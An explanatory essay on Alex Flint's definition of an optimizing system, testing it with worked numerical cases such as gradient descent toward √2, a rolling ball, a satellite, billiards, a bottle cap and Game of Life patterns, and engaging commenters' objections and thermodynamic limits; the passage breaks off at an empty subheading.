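# Alex Flint's test cases for optimization: balls, bottle caps, trees and satellites

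## The definition and how to apply it to a case

Alex Flint defined an optimizing system in *The ground of optimization* (2020) as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of arrangements to a small set of them, and that keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. Flint, an AI alignment researcher, applied the definition to about a dozen cases, including a ball in a valley, a tree, a capped bottle and a satellite.

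The word "optimization" already had two settled uses. In computer science, an optimization algorithm is a program that finds where a function is largest or smallest. In engineering, optimizing a nail factory means getting more nails from it for the same money. Flint wanted a single account that would cover the program, the factory and a crew building a house, and explain why some things that look a little like optimization are not.

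### Yudkowsky's measure

The best-known earlier account came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, in two 2008 blog posts. The first, *Optimization*, starts with the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car contains about 10^29 atoms, and almost none of the ways to arrange that many atoms would produce a vehicle, let alone one as good as the Corolla. The process that produced the car therefore hit a very small target in a very large space of possible arrangements, and Yudkowsky proposed measuring the power of the process by how small the target was.

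The recipe needs two ingredients: a list of possible outcomes, and a ranking of them by what the process "prefers". Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that occurred, and compare that count with the total:

optimization power = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable, and the unit is the bit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, gives a small example. If a process achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight are at least as good. Eight divided by two is 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the process has exerted 2 bits. An outcome with one chance in 1,024 of being matched or beaten at random scores 10 bits, and one with a chance in a million scores about 20. When the outcomes are not equally likely, the count is replaced by the probability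 that a result at least this good would have occurred by default, with no optimizer around. The score then depends on what one takes the default to be, which is not always obvious.

In the second post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky added that an improbable result shows an optimizer at work only if there is no better description that avoids talk of optimization. If a coin always comes up heads, "it always comes up heads" describes the facts without attributing a goal to the coin. Talk of optimization is useful when an observer who interferes with a system cannot predict its intermediate steps in detail, but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Yudkowsky called this an epistemic criterion because it depends on what the observer can predict. A mind powerful enough to model a human brain as moving parts might not need the idea that humans optimize anything. Yudkowsky's post mentions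 interference in only half a sentence, but Flint later based the whole definition on it.

### Filan's challenge

In 2018 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, objected to a family of definitions that he took to include Yudkowsky's. Under these definitions, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity ends up much higher than it would have if the system had been absent or had acted randomly.

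Filan's first counterexample, which he credited largely to Abram Demski, was the lid on a bottle of water. The lid keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, and this effect can look impressive when measured in bits. As a toy calculation, suppose the bottle takes up 1/1,024 of a sealed room, and that without a lid each water molecule would be equally likely to turn up anywhere in the room. Then each molecule that remains in the bottle contributes 10 bits, and a real bottle holds more than 10^24 molecules. Yet the lid is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose.

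Filan conceded that this example does not quite refute Yudkowsky, who can reply that "rigid object of a certain shape" is the simpler description. The reply made Filan uneasy, since a clumsy optimizer with easily predictable flaws ought to count as an optimizer too. He also offered a second example, the liver, which is too complicated and hard to describe for the same reply to work. If a liver stopped working, its owner would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do, with the rest of the body held fixed, that would make the owner much richer. By the counterfactual standard, the liver optimizes its owner's bank balance. Filan thought this plainly wrong. The liver breaks down waste products and makes proteins, and it is connected with money through evolution and digestion.

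Filan instead wanted a criterion that one could check from a system's inner workings, ideally without running it. His guiding example was gradient ascent, a procedure that repeatedly steps in whichever direction increases a function. Anyone who reads the algorithm can see that each step improves the objective a little. His concern was that a programmer might train a neural network to control something without realising that the network had itself become an optimizer, with an objective that had matched the programmer's only up to that point. It would be better to discover this by inspecting the network than by running it.

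Flint's answer does not meet that demand, because his test concerns what a system does over time and under interference. Applying it requires running the system or knowing enough to predict how it would run. This is a problem for Filan's programmer, but less of one for someone who first wants to know what "optimization" means. On its page *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail distinguishes a definition, which determines whether a system is optimizing, from the practical method needed to find out. Dovetail also reports that the field has no accepted formal definition, and still lists the capped bottle among the difficult cases.

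### What the definition says

In Flint's fullest wording, an optimizing system has "a tendency to evolve towards one of a set of configurations" from any starting point in some larger set, and it still tends towards the smaller set despite perturbations.

A configuration is one complete arrangement of the system, and the configuration space is the set of all arrangements it could be in, as the person analysing it describes them. The target set contains the configurations towards which the system tends, and may have one member or many. The basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the system tends towards the target set. The name comes from the image of a landscape with hollows, where a ball released anywhere inside a hollow rolls to the bottom. A perturbation is a change to the system from outside while it is running. "Tendency" is the loosest word in the definition, since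 Flint attaches no probability to it.

Flint's definition does not mention a mind, a goal, a preference or an optimizer. Yudkowsky began with a process that has preferences and looked at what it had done to the world. Flint instead treats the process and the thing it acts on as a single system and asks how that system evolves under the laws of physics.

Flint acknowledged that the idea is close to that of an attractor, which mathematicians have long used. In the theory of dynamical systems, which studies anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from all nearby states. A reviewer of the essay argued that this makes the clause about perturbations redundant, because a system that is still inside the basin after a push will, by definition, head for the target set. This seems right for a single push if the description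 of the system leaves out nothing relevant. The clause still matters in practice, because people usually find out where a system's basin ends by pushing the system.

Flint states the definition three times in the essay, with slight differences. In the opening summary, a closed physical system goes from a "broad" basin to a "small" set of targets. In the introduction, he says much the same about "some part of the universe". Only the later formal statement explicitly makes the basin larger than the target set. The difference can matter because a target set might be tiny compared with the whole configuration space and yet exactly as large as the basin, in which case the system never moves from a larger set to a smaller one. Flint's worked examples show that he means small relative to the basin. But the formal statement doesn't specify how much larger the basin must be, so someone who relied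 on it alone could apply the definition to a system whose basin is only slightly larger than its target set.

### The test, step by step

Flint takes most of his cases through the same few headings. Put in order, they amount to a procedure.

1. **Describe the whole system and its configuration space.** The description has to include whatever does the work as well as whatever it works on. For a computer searching for a number, Flint takes the configurations to be arrangements of the computer's atoms. The number line would be the tempting choice, but a number line does nothing by itself, and the analyst would have left the engine out of the picture.
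2. **Name the basin of attraction and the target set.** The analyst chooses both, so it is worth asking whether another reasonable choice would change the verdict.
3. **Disturb the system and see whether it recovers.** Recovery means heading for the same target set again, though perhaps for a different member of it. The system need not survive every kind of disturbance, but there has to be some kind that it does survive.
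4. **Compare the sizes of the two sets.** The target set must be smaller than the basin. Flint's verdict that the capped bottle is not an optimizing system rests mainly on this step.
5. **Only then ask whether one part does the optimizing.** Sometimes a part stands out and sometimes none does. Flint accordingly gives neither a yes nor a no to the question about the liver.

Flint offers three ways to grade a system that meets the definition. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of perturbation the system can take, and how large, while still heading for the same target set. A self-driving car can cope if someone moves it to another spot on the road, but not if someone alters critical bits of the code in its computer.

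Duality is the extent to which the system splits into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. In a highly dualistic system, the optimized part can often withstand large disturbances, while small damage to the optimizing part stops the optimization.

A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system.

### Building a house in a sealed chamber

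Flint's example of building a house illustrates the steps. In it, a closed chamber contains people, food and beds for them, lighting, a power source, building materials and a blueprint. The people have instructions to build the house and a reason to do it. All of this together is the system, and its configurations are the possible arrangements of the chamber's contents.

The target set consists of the arrangements in which the materials form a house that matches the blueprint. Flint defines the basin as all possible arrangements of "viable humans and building materials". This is a little too broad, because it would include arrangements in which the crew has lost the blueprint or no longer cares about the job. The description of the basin should also require that the crew has the blueprint and wants to build the house.

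If someone took down a few walls of the partly built house at night and moved the timber to the far end of the site, the crew would find the timber in the morning, put up new walls and keep building the same house. The system would recover without anyone having to plan for that particular disturbance.

Finished houses are a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the materials. In a toy version, suppose the house needs 20 identical wall panels and the site has 100 places where a panel can lie, with stacking allowed. If each panel carries a label, there are 100^20, or 10^40, ways to distribute them. The design calls for one panel in each of 20 particular places, and because the panels are interchangeable, about 2.4 × 10^18 of those arrangements satisfy it. Roughly one arrangement in 4 × 10^21 is therefore a finished house. The fraction would be far smaller for real building materials,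 which can also be cut, bent or installed upside down.

On Yudkowsky's measure, with every arrangement equally likely by default, that toy house scores about 72 bits, and it would score the same if the crew had finished long ago and left. His figure measures how far somebody optimized the house, while Flint's test is whether anything in the chamber is still moving the arrangement towards the blueprint. Once the crew has left, a wall that someone takes down stays down, so the chamber with the finished house in it is not an optimizing system under Flint's definition, however strong the evidence that builders once worked there.

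On the last step, Flint does not say how far the house-building system divides into two parts, but the crew and the materials are an obvious first split. The blueprint also gives a rough idea of retargeting. If someone replaced it with the plan of a different house, the same crew would build that house just as persistently. Replacing the blueprint is not a microscopic change, but it is small compared with the difference between the two houses.

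Scrambling the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough would end the process, because there would soon be no living people in it or nothing left to build with. The contents would then no longer tend towards a house or any other small set of arrangements. Flint says that a system pushed out of its basin in this way "dies". Milder interference can also prevent the house from ever standing. If the intruder returns every night and removes more wall than the crew can build in a day, the system stays inside its basin but gets no nearer to the target set. The phrase "despite perturbations" in the definition doesn't specify how often they may occur.

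## Does the system recover when disturbed? Square roots, balls, billiards and satellites

When a wall goes missing overnight, the builders recover because they notice it is gone and know what the house should look like. Flint's simplest example is a computer program a few lines long that recovers without detecting the disturbance.

### The square root of two

The program in *The ground of optimization* minimises the function (x² − 2)², which is zero when x is √2 or −√2 and positive everywhere else. It uses gradient descent, the downhill version of the gradient ascent in Filan's example, and the length of each step is proportional to the slope at the current estimate. The slope at x is 4x(x² − 2), and Flint's step size is 0.001, so each pass through the loop follows the rule

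x ← x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2)

At a starting estimate of 1, the slope is −4, and the first pass raises the estimate to 1.004. Near √2, each pass removes about 1.6% of the remaining error. After roughly 1,300 passes, the slope is within 10^−8 of zero and the program stops.

Suppose someone pauses the program partway through and overwrites the estimate with 3. The slope there is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916 and the one after that is about 2.840. The error keeps shrinking, and the program reaches √2 after about 1,300 more passes. Most software does not recover like this. Flint points out that overwriting a variable that a web server is using would probably cause a crash or a wrong answer.

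Flint says the first guess can be any number, and he takes the basin of attraction to include "each representable floating point number", meaning every number the computer can store, but testing a few values shows that the basin is smaller.

| Starting estimate | After one pass | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.004 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.004 | −√2 |
| 15.8 | 0.149 | √2 |
| 16 | −0.256 | −√2 |
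| 22 | −20.4 | √2 |
| 100 | −3,899 | grows without limit |

The pattern is easier to see if one rewrites the rule as x ← x(1.008 − 0.004x²). When x is between 0 and √252, which is about 15.9, the bracket is positive, so the next estimate is positive too. It is also never more than about 6.2. From there the estimate closes in on √2, because the bracket is greater than 1 below √2 and less than 1 above it, and the steps are too small to jump across. Every start between 0 and √252 therefore leads to √2. (The stopping rule creates a tiny exception: within about a billionth of zero, the slope is already so small that the program quits at once.)

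At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the estimate never moves. Negative starts mirror positive ones, which is why −1 goes to −√2. From 22, the estimate jumps across zero twice before it settles at √2, so the basin of √2 has some detached pieces beyond 15.9. From starts above about 22.4, each estimate overshoots by more than the one before. From 100, the numbers become too large for Python to store by the sixth pass.

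In a separate discussion of gradient descent, Flint assumes a convex function, one shaped like a single bowl, and says that the algorithm will then certainly reach the lowest point. The function (x² − 2)² isn't convex, since it has a hump at zero between two low points. Convexity alone wouldn't guarantee convergence, though. The function x⁴ is convex, but with the same step size the estimate diverges from any start beyond about 22.4. A smaller step widens the basin but slows the program. With a step of 0.00001 on (x² − 2)², every start between 0 and about 158 would lead to √2.

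Flint also claimed that a disturbed run would give the same answer as an undisturbed one, down to the last bit. When a commenter asked about the last digit, he conceded that most numerical algorithms are not quite that stable. His own program is less exact than this suggests, because it stops about 6 × 10^−10 away from √2. A run that approaches from below and a run that approaches from above therefore give answers that differ in the ninth decimal place. The target set is a short interval around √2.

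This doesn't change the verdict, because the program still moves from a wide range of estimates to a very narrow one and still recovers if someone overwrites the estimate with any number in the wide range.

### A solver with no guesses to disturb

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in a comment that Flint's definition requires time, because a system has to start outside the target set and later end up inside it. Yet a program could minimize (x² − 2)² by setting the slope 4x(x² − 2) equal to zero, finding the three solutions 0, √2 and −√2, comparing the function's values there (4, 0 and 0), and reporting √2. Such a program optimizes in the ordinary sense without ever holding an intermediate guess. Wentworth also mentioned a program that tests many candidates in parallel and picks the best. He found it surprising that a definition of optimization should need time, since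 the usual statement of an optimization problem, "find the x that makes f(x) largest", doesn't involve time.

Flint called the case fascinating and asked why the dependence on time was a problem. The discussion then turned to the iterative routines that such solvers often contain. The quadratic formula, for example, requires a square root, which computers often find by successive approximation. Likewise, the algebraic solver above produces the symbol √2, which something like Flint's loop may still have to turn into 1.41421. Wentworth answered that the inner loop solves only a subproblem. He thought this could matter for AI, because a system might use iterative optimizers for small pieces of its reasoning and combine the results in some other way. Making sure that each piece pursues the right aims would then not guarantee that the whole system does.

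Wentworth seems to be right about the ordinary meaning of "optimization". If someone changes a coefficient halfway through the algebra, the error carries through to the answer, so the solver fails Flint's test even though computer scientists would call it an optimization algorithm. Another commenter suggested using "maximize" for finding the best value and "optimize" for improving step by step. That would make the terms clearer, but Flint set out to explain what optimization algorithms have in common with builders and factories, and his definition would still leave out some of those algorithms.

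### Why the ball needs friction

Flint's ball in a valley seems to be the simplest physical case. The basin is every place in the valley where the ball could start, and the target set is the valley's low point, or all of its low points if it has several. If someone moves the ball or changes its speed, it still ends up at a low point. But it stops rolling if someone reshapes it into a cube, and a barrier can block it unless a robot lifts it over.

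Flint doesn't mention friction, but his verdict depends on it. Without friction, a ball released 1 metre above the bottom would pass the lowest point at about 4.4 metres per second, climb 1 metre up the other side, and keep rolling back and forth forever. It would be at the bottom only for an instant on each crossing, when it would be moving fastest. A shove would permanently change the height of the swing.

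Now suppose friction turns a tenth of the ball's energy into heat on each crossing. The swings reach heights of 90, 81 and then 73 centimetres, and after 44 crossings they are less than 1 centimetre high. If a shove adds energy, friction removes that too. Gravity determines where the low point is, but the ball stays there because of friction, so a complete description of the system has to include both.

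One commenter complained that Flint's definition never says what it means to evolve "towards" the target set. It can't mean getting closer at every moment, because the ball repeatedly rolls through the bottom and away from it. In this case, the steady progress is the fall in the ball's energy.

Dovetail's page *Defining optimization* counts attractors like the resting point of a ball as "boring optimization" and treats agents as the more interesting class. Some readers may feel that a ball coming to rest is too simple to be called optimization.

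### The satellite

Flint says a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push moves it into a different orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

For example, a satellite in a circular orbit 400 kilometres up, about 6,770 kilometres from the centre of the Earth, travels at about 7,670 metres per second. Suppose a forward push speeds it up by 10 metres per second. For a push this small, the average of the orbit's greatest and least distances from the Earth's centre grows by a fraction of about 2 × 10 ÷ 7,670, or 0.26%, which is 17.7 kilometres. The satellite still returns to the point where it was pushed, 400 kilometres up, so the far side of the orbit rises by twice the increase in the average, or about 35 kilometres. Each lap takes 22 seconds longer. If gravity is the only force, the satellite will stay in this new orbit, between 400 and 435 kilometres up,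 indefinitely.

Later in the essay, Flint contradicts this verdict. He gives "a satellite in orbit" as an example of a limit cycle, which he describes as a system settling into a loop of states that all belong to the target set. For an ideal satellite, the earlier verdict is correct. A closed loop is a limit cycle only if neighbouring paths spiral into it or away from it. A pendulum clock has a stable limit cycle. If someone makes the pendulum swing too wide, friction brings it back to its usual arc, and if the swing is a little too narrow, small pushes from the clock's mechanism build it up again. The paths neighbouring an ideal orbit are closed loops too, so a satellite that moves onto one of them stays on it, just as the ball without friction keeps whatever swing the last shove gave it.

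#### With air or thrusters

Real satellites at 400 kilometres meet a little air, which removes energy from their motion much as friction does for the ball. One reader of the essay pointed out that this changes the verdict if the target set is wreckage on the ground. The 10-metre-per-second push delays the satellite's fall but doesn't prevent it. Only a push of more than about 3,200 metres per second would make the satellite escape the Earth and so leave the basin.

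Another commenter raised a similar example, asking whether adding a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy creates a system that optimizes for a large black hole. Flint said it does, and compared it to a ball rolling downhill. This example needs the same qualification as the ball, because a star orbiting a black hole falls in only if something takes away its energy or changes its course.

The same reader noted that many satellites carry thrusters to keep them in a chosen orbit. After the forward push, the onboard computer could fire the thrusters to give an equal backward push when the satellite next passed the same point. This would restore the old orbit but leave the satellite 22 seconds behind schedule. Flint's remark about limit cycles would then be right, since the satellite would return to the loop from neighbouring orbits. It could do this only until its fuel ran out. A 1,000-kilogram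 satellite carrying 100 kilograms of propellant, with an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second, could make about 23 such corrections.

If the target is the chosen orbit, air drag is a disturbance and the thrusters are part of the system. If the target is wreckage on the ground, drag moves the satellite toward it and a thruster firing is the disturbance. The reader correctly concluded that the verdict depends on where one draws the system's boundary, but that choice is limited. A satellite with working thrusters and one without are different objects that will end up in different places, and Flint's rule of including whatever moves the system toward the target requires the analyst to say which one they mean. The analyst has more freedom in choosing the time period. The same satellite may keep to its orbit for years and then come down once its tanks are empty.

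### The billiard table

Flint says that a billiard table with the balls in motion is not an optimizing system either. If someone moves one ball, the later collisions change and the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. Collisions magnify small differences. If each one made a difference ten times larger, a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre would grow to 10 centimetres after four collisions. Flint concludes that the table has no target set that it moves toward despite disturbance, and no robust dimensions.

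However, a different final arrangement counts against the table only if the target set is a single arrangement. Flint allows a ball in a valley with several low points to settle in any of them. If the target set is "all balls at rest", the table reaches it from any starting motion and after any shove, because friction slows every ball. This set is also small if a configuration includes each ball's motion as well as its position. In a toy calculation with 16 balls and 100 categories of motion for each, one of which is "at rest", only one of the 100^16, or 10^32, combinations has every ball at rest. Described this way, the table meets Flint's definition.

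Flint could answer that a configuration should record only positions. The table would then not count as an optimizing system, because the balls can stop in practically any arrangement and the target set would fill nearly the whole space. But he counts a change of velocity among the disturbances that the ball in the valley survives, so it would be odd to leave velocity out for the table. Unlike the valley, though, the table narrows down only how the balls move, not where they are.

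The reader who raised the satellite's thrusters proposed another target set for the table, in which all the balls are in the pockets. On a table without friction, where collisions lose no energy, the balls would keep bouncing until each one happened to drop into a pocket. The pockets would have to absorb some energy, or a ball could bounce out again. The reader admitted that some balls might fall into a repeating pattern and never reach a pocket. For example, a ball could bounce straight back and forth between two opposite cushions. The reader argued that a real table also tends towards this target set, and that friction is merely a perturbation that can stop it from getting there.

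This last step is hard to accept, because friction acts on every ball all the time, and on a real table it usually stops most of them before they reach a pocket. Treating friction as outside interference therefore doesn't describe a real table. The target set of balls at rest avoids this problem, because friction brings the balls to rest.

### What "despite perturbations" adds

Flint's argument against the billiard table relies on the clause about perturbations. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, called that clause redundant in a review, arguing that a system still inside its basin after a push will head for the target set anyway. Her review won $200 in the *2020 Review*, the forum LessWrong's look back at its posts from that year.

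For single pushes, the cases support Kosoy. Overwriting the program's estimate with 3 or 100 has the same effect as starting it at that number. The ideal satellite does not return to its orbit after a push, and for the same reason it would not approach that orbit from a neighbouring one. For the billiard table, the answer depends on the choice of target set, and moving a ball partway through is equivalent to choosing a different starting point.

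Flint did not know whether dynamical systems theory covers attractors that operate along only some of a system's dimensions, and Kosoy replied that this is completely standard. On a billiard table, for example, the balls' speeds all go to zero, while their positions can end up almost anywhere.

The clause does add something when the description of the system is incomplete. Suppose an analyst treats the current estimate as the program's whole configuration. The step size is then fixed, so trying different starting estimates can't show what happens if someone changes it from 0.001 to 1. With a step size of 1, an estimate of 1 would be followed by 5, then −455, and then by numbers ever further from zero. Flint avoids this gap by including every atom of the computer in the configuration, so a computer with the wrong step size is a configuration outside the basin.

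A basin describes where a system goes if nobody interferes again, so it doesn't cover repeated disturbances like the nightly intruder at the building site. Suppose someone adds 0.001 to the estimate after every pass through Flint's loop. The estimate would settle near 1.473, where the slope is 1 and each downward correction cancels the next addition. It would stay inside the basin of √2 without reaching √2, and the program would never stop because the slope would never fall below 10^−8.

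## Is the target set smaller than the basin? The bottle cap, the universe and sealed boxes

A system can recover from a push and still fail Flint's definition if its target set is no smaller than its basin. This is his main answer to Filan's challenge about the lid on a bottle of water.

In *The ground of optimization*, the system is the bottle, the cap and the water molecules, and a configuration is any arrangement of the molecules inside or outside the bottle. Flint takes both the basin and the target set to be the arrangements with all the water inside. The water therefore never moves from a larger set to a smaller one and only stays where it is, much as the molecules of a rock on a beach stay bound to one another. Flint also objects that if someone moves a molecule outside the bottle, nothing brings it back. He adds that this is the same point. If the molecule did come back, the arrangement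 with one molecule outside would belong to the basin, and the basin would be larger than the target set.

In reply to a comment, Flint suggested grading optimization by the relative size of the two sets. In bits, that is

log₂ (size of basin ÷ size of target set)

For the capped bottle, the target set and the basin are equal, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0 bits. The same bottle scored 10 bits per molecule on Yudkowsky's measure when it took up 1/1,024 of a sealed room. Yudkowsky compares the target with every place where the water might have been, while Flint compares it only with the places from which the water would end up in the bottle. An ordinary cap keeps outside water from getting in, so those places are all inside the bottle.

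### A cap that lets water in but not out

The reader who raised the satellite's thrusters thought Flint's choice of basin had determined his verdict. Flint made the basin equal to the target set, but he could have included arrangements with water outside the bottle. The reader then imagined a cap that lets molecules into the bottle but not out. Molecules loose in a sealed room would bounce around until they hit the cap, and eventually all of them would be in the bottle. If the bottle holds 1 litre and the room 1,024 litres, this narrows each molecule's position by 10 bits.

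The choice of basin is less free than this suggests, because an analyst can name a basin that is too small but cannot add starting points from which the water never reaches the target set. Taking the largest basin that works removes the arbitrariness. The verdicts on the two caps then differ because the caps behave differently. The largest basin for the ordinary cap is the set of arrangements with all the water inside the bottle, while for the special cap it is every arrangement in the room.

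Physicists have spent more than a century explaining why the special cap can't work unaided. In 1871 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, later named Maxwell's demon, that opens and closes a hole between two vessels of gas, sorting fast molecules from slow ones without doing any work. Charles Bennett's *Demons, Engines and the Second Law* (1987) describes a one-way valve for molecules as one of the simplest versions of the demon. Such a valve could fill a tank with compressed air without any work and run a pneumatic drill on the heat of the surrounding air. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the total entropy of a closed system does not fall. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of arrangements available to the system.

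The obvious design is a very small spring-loaded trapdoor that opens only inwards. The spring has to be weak enough for a single molecule to push the door open. But molecules constantly hit the door, so it warms up to the temperature of the gas and starts to flap at random. While it is open, molecules pass in both directions. When it slams shut, it sometimes knocks a molecule back out. In a gas at uniform temperature and pressure, the door knocks molecules out exactly as often as molecules push their way in.

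Skordos and Zurek (1991), in *Maxwell's Demon, Rectifiers, and the Second Law*, simulated a trapdoor between two equal chambers of gas. When they kept one chamber much fuller than the other, the door worked as a valve, and with 500 molecules the flow was 22 times greater in the easy direction than in the hard one. When they left the system alone, the effect disappeared. In a run with 20 molecules, the chamber that a working valve would have filled held 48.6% of them on average, close to the 48.4% they had predicted from the space the door took up. When they cooled the door to 11 kelvin in a gas at 270 kelvin, it kept about 76% of the molecules on the favoured side, even though molecules could leak back through a second, open hole.

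A cold trapdoor does not violate the second law, because something has to keep it cold. Bennett's accounting also gives the minimum entropy that the machinery must add elsewhere to gather the water back into the bottle. Each doubling of the volume open to a molecule adds one bit of entropy, and going from 1 litre to 1,024 litres takes ten doublings, so the minimum is 10 bits per molecule. At room temperature, this comes to about 1 joule of waste heat for each milligram of water vapour.

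An intelligent demon could watch the molecules and open the door at the right moments, but it would have to record what it saw. Rolf Landauer of IBM had shown that erasing a memory must add entropy to the surroundings. Clearing n bits turns 2^n possible states of the memory into one, so the surroundings must gain at least n bits of entropy. Bennett concluded that a demon can observe molecules without causing such an increase, but can't erase its records of them without causing one. A demon with a huge blank memory could postpone the increase by keeping its old records until the memory filled up.

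So a one-way cap together with its refrigerator would be an optimizing system. When a commenter suggested that water in a sealed container might evaporate and collect in a puddle, Flint replied that a container engineered to evaporate water poured anywhere into it and condense it in the centre would also qualify. Like the cap, this container needs something to keep carrying heat away, because its centre must stay cooler than the rest and condensing water gives off heat.

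### Bottle caps in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) looked for Flint's cases in a world simple enough for exact definitions. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

They call a pattern robust for a target within a set of surroundings if the board reaches the target from all of them. The basin of attraction is the largest such set. They put disturbances on the board at the start instead of interfering later. For example, they can add a moving pattern that will hit the first one some steps later.

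| Pattern | Flint's case | What happens when something disturbs it | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, a square of four live cells | Capped bottle | Regrows any one missing cell, but an extra cell beside it can destroy it | No |
| Glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally | Satellite | Does not go back to its old path | No |
| Eater, a pattern that absorbs gliders | Ball in a valley | Swallows gliders that arrive along the right line and regains its shape | Yes |

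The block is very fragile. If someone places one live cell against its side, two of the block's own cells have four live neighbours each and die at the next step, and three steps later the whole board is empty. But the block repairs one kind of damage. When one of its four cells is missing, the empty place has three live neighbours, so the cell comes back at the next step. Counting only the complete block and the four damaged versions, five arrangements lead to one, a reduction of about 2.3 bits. Flint's formal statement requires only that the basin be larger than the target set, so even the block counts as an optimizer. A commenter on Flint's essay made the same point about real bottle caps, which spring back into shape after a slight squeeze. To exclude either one, the formal statement would need to set a minimum ratio of basin size to target set size.

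Krakovna and Kumar originally listed the empty board as an optimizing system too. Its target set contains only the empty board, and it "recovers" whenever someone adds a few live cells that then die out. They withdrew the example when they realised that the same is true of every finite pattern. A lone live cell placed far from a block, a glider or any other finite pattern dies at the next step and doesn't affect the pattern. If this counts as recovery, then every finite pattern is an optimizing system, which they found "not very interesting".

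One commenter was willing to accept that result because the board then contains two independent systems. The commenter compared it to a universe in which people go about their business on Earth while two planets 20 light years away fall towards each other. That universe as a whole tends towards a planetary collision, whatever the people do. This seems right, but it means that a whole system may count as an optimizing system for reasons unrelated to the part we care about.

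### Dummy variables

The same weakness lets an analyst inflate a score. Another commenter on Flint's essay pointed out that one can add dummy variables to the description of any system, along with a rule that resets them to zero at every step. The basin then grows with each added variable while the target set stays the same size. A program that only sets a variable to zero is a less artificial case. If the variable has 80 bits, the program scores 80 bits, more than the 72 bits of the toy house with its 20 wall panels.

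Flint insists on describing physical atoms, which rules out variables that exist only on paper but not a real memory chip that a computer keeps wiping. By Landauer's argument, that computer squeezes many states into one and gives off heat in doing so. So the 80 bits are real, but they don't measure how hard the task was. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest adequate description of each system, but conceded that analysts might still disagree about which description is simplest.

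### The universe and the metal bar

In physics, a microstate is the exact state of every particle, and a macrostate is a coarse description, such as "gas spread evenly through the room", that covers a great many microstates. Whether the universe is an optimizing system depends on whether one counts microstates or macrostates.

The second law implies that the universe is heading for maximum entropy, a nearly uniform thin gas. If that gas is the target set and the basin is every possible configuration of the universe, the two sets are almost the same size. Flint points out that almost all configurations are at or near maximum entropy, and only a tiny fraction contain stars, galaxies or anything else of note. The universe therefore does not qualify as an optimizing system, or is only an "extremely weak" case.

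A commenter replied that macrostates are what people care about, and that if we count those, the universe is an extremely powerful but slow optimizer, because many different macrostates all lead to one.

The score depends heavily on whether one counts macrostates or individual arrangements of molecules. For example, a box might hold a million gas molecules, with the target being to have between 49.5% and 50.5% of them in the left half. If a macrostate is the number of molecules on the left, 10,001 of the 1,000,001 macrostates are in the target set, which gives a score of 6.6 bits. If one instead counts the 2^1,000,000 ways of assigning each molecule to a side, all but about one in 10^22 are in the target set, and the score is practically zero.

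The commenter's other example was a metal bar that is hot at one end. Heat spreads until the whole bar is the same temperature, whatever the starting pattern, as long as the heat doesn't vaporize the metal. The bar is also very robust, since cutting off a small piece doesn't stop the process, whereas removing a small piece of a computer might stop whatever the computer was doing. If the bar is described by its temperature pattern, it clearly counts as an optimizing system. The commenter worried that every closed physical system would then count as optimizing for higher entropy.

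Flint's way of counting has some merit, because the number of macrostates depends on how finely someone chooses to divide them. An analyst who recorded the gas to the nearest tenth, for example, would get a different score. Physicists often divide the space of positions and momenta into small cells of equal size, an approach that *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) calls standard. Counting these cells gives nearly the same proportions as counting microstates, which favours Flint's verdict on the universe.

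But Flint doesn't count this way everywhere. Suppose a 100-gram ball rolls around in a sealed valley and comes to rest 1 metre lower. Friction has then turned about 1 joule of its energy into heat. The atoms of the ball and the valley can share this heat in so many ways that the entropy rises by about 3 × 10^20 bits. The microstates with the ball at the bottom therefore make up nearly the whole basin, as the microstates of the uniform gas do. The ball passes only if the analyst looks at its position and speed and ignores the heat, which is a coarse description like the temperature pattern of the bar.

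### Why nothing in a sealed box can shrink its basin

One commenter drew a much broader conclusion, that no closed physical system meets Flint's definition. A growing tree isn't a closed system, because it takes in sunlight and gives off heat, so the commenter considered fungal spores in a closed box of dirt and air. Entropy in the box rises as a mushroom grows, even though the mushroom looks more orderly than dirt, because the fungus burns some of its food. Burning a gram of sugar creates more than 10^24 bits of entropy. The atoms in the box can therefore be arranged in far more ways when it contains the mushroom, its waste gases and its heat than when it contained the spores and the food.

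The objection follows from the reversibility of physics. If the exact state of a closed system is known, the laws of motion determine its past as well as its future, so two different microstates can never turn into the same one. Suppose a basin contains 1,000 microstates. After any length of time, they will have become 1,000 different microstates, which cannot fit into a target set of 100. Real systems have a continuous range of states, and the equivalent result for them is Liouville's theorem, by which a region of states can change shape but always keeps its volume.

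On this view, Flint's remark about the universe slightly overstates how much it optimizes. If the total volume of states is finite, as many microstates leave the maximum-entropy set as enter it over any period, so the basin doesn't shrink at all and the score is exactly zero.

The Game of Life is different, because its rules are not reversible. As Margolus (1984) observed, if an area of the board is empty now, no one can tell whether it was empty one step ago or held a few isolated live cells that have just died. This is how an eater can destroy a glider and leave no trace. Altair (2022), in *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research*, recommended studying grids with reversible rules instead. Every history on a finite board of that kind eventually returns to its starting point, so long-term optimization is impossible. When two moving patterns collide under reversible rules,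 some live cells must eventually leave the area. A reversible eater would similarly have to release something after absorbing a glider.

#### Flint's two repairs

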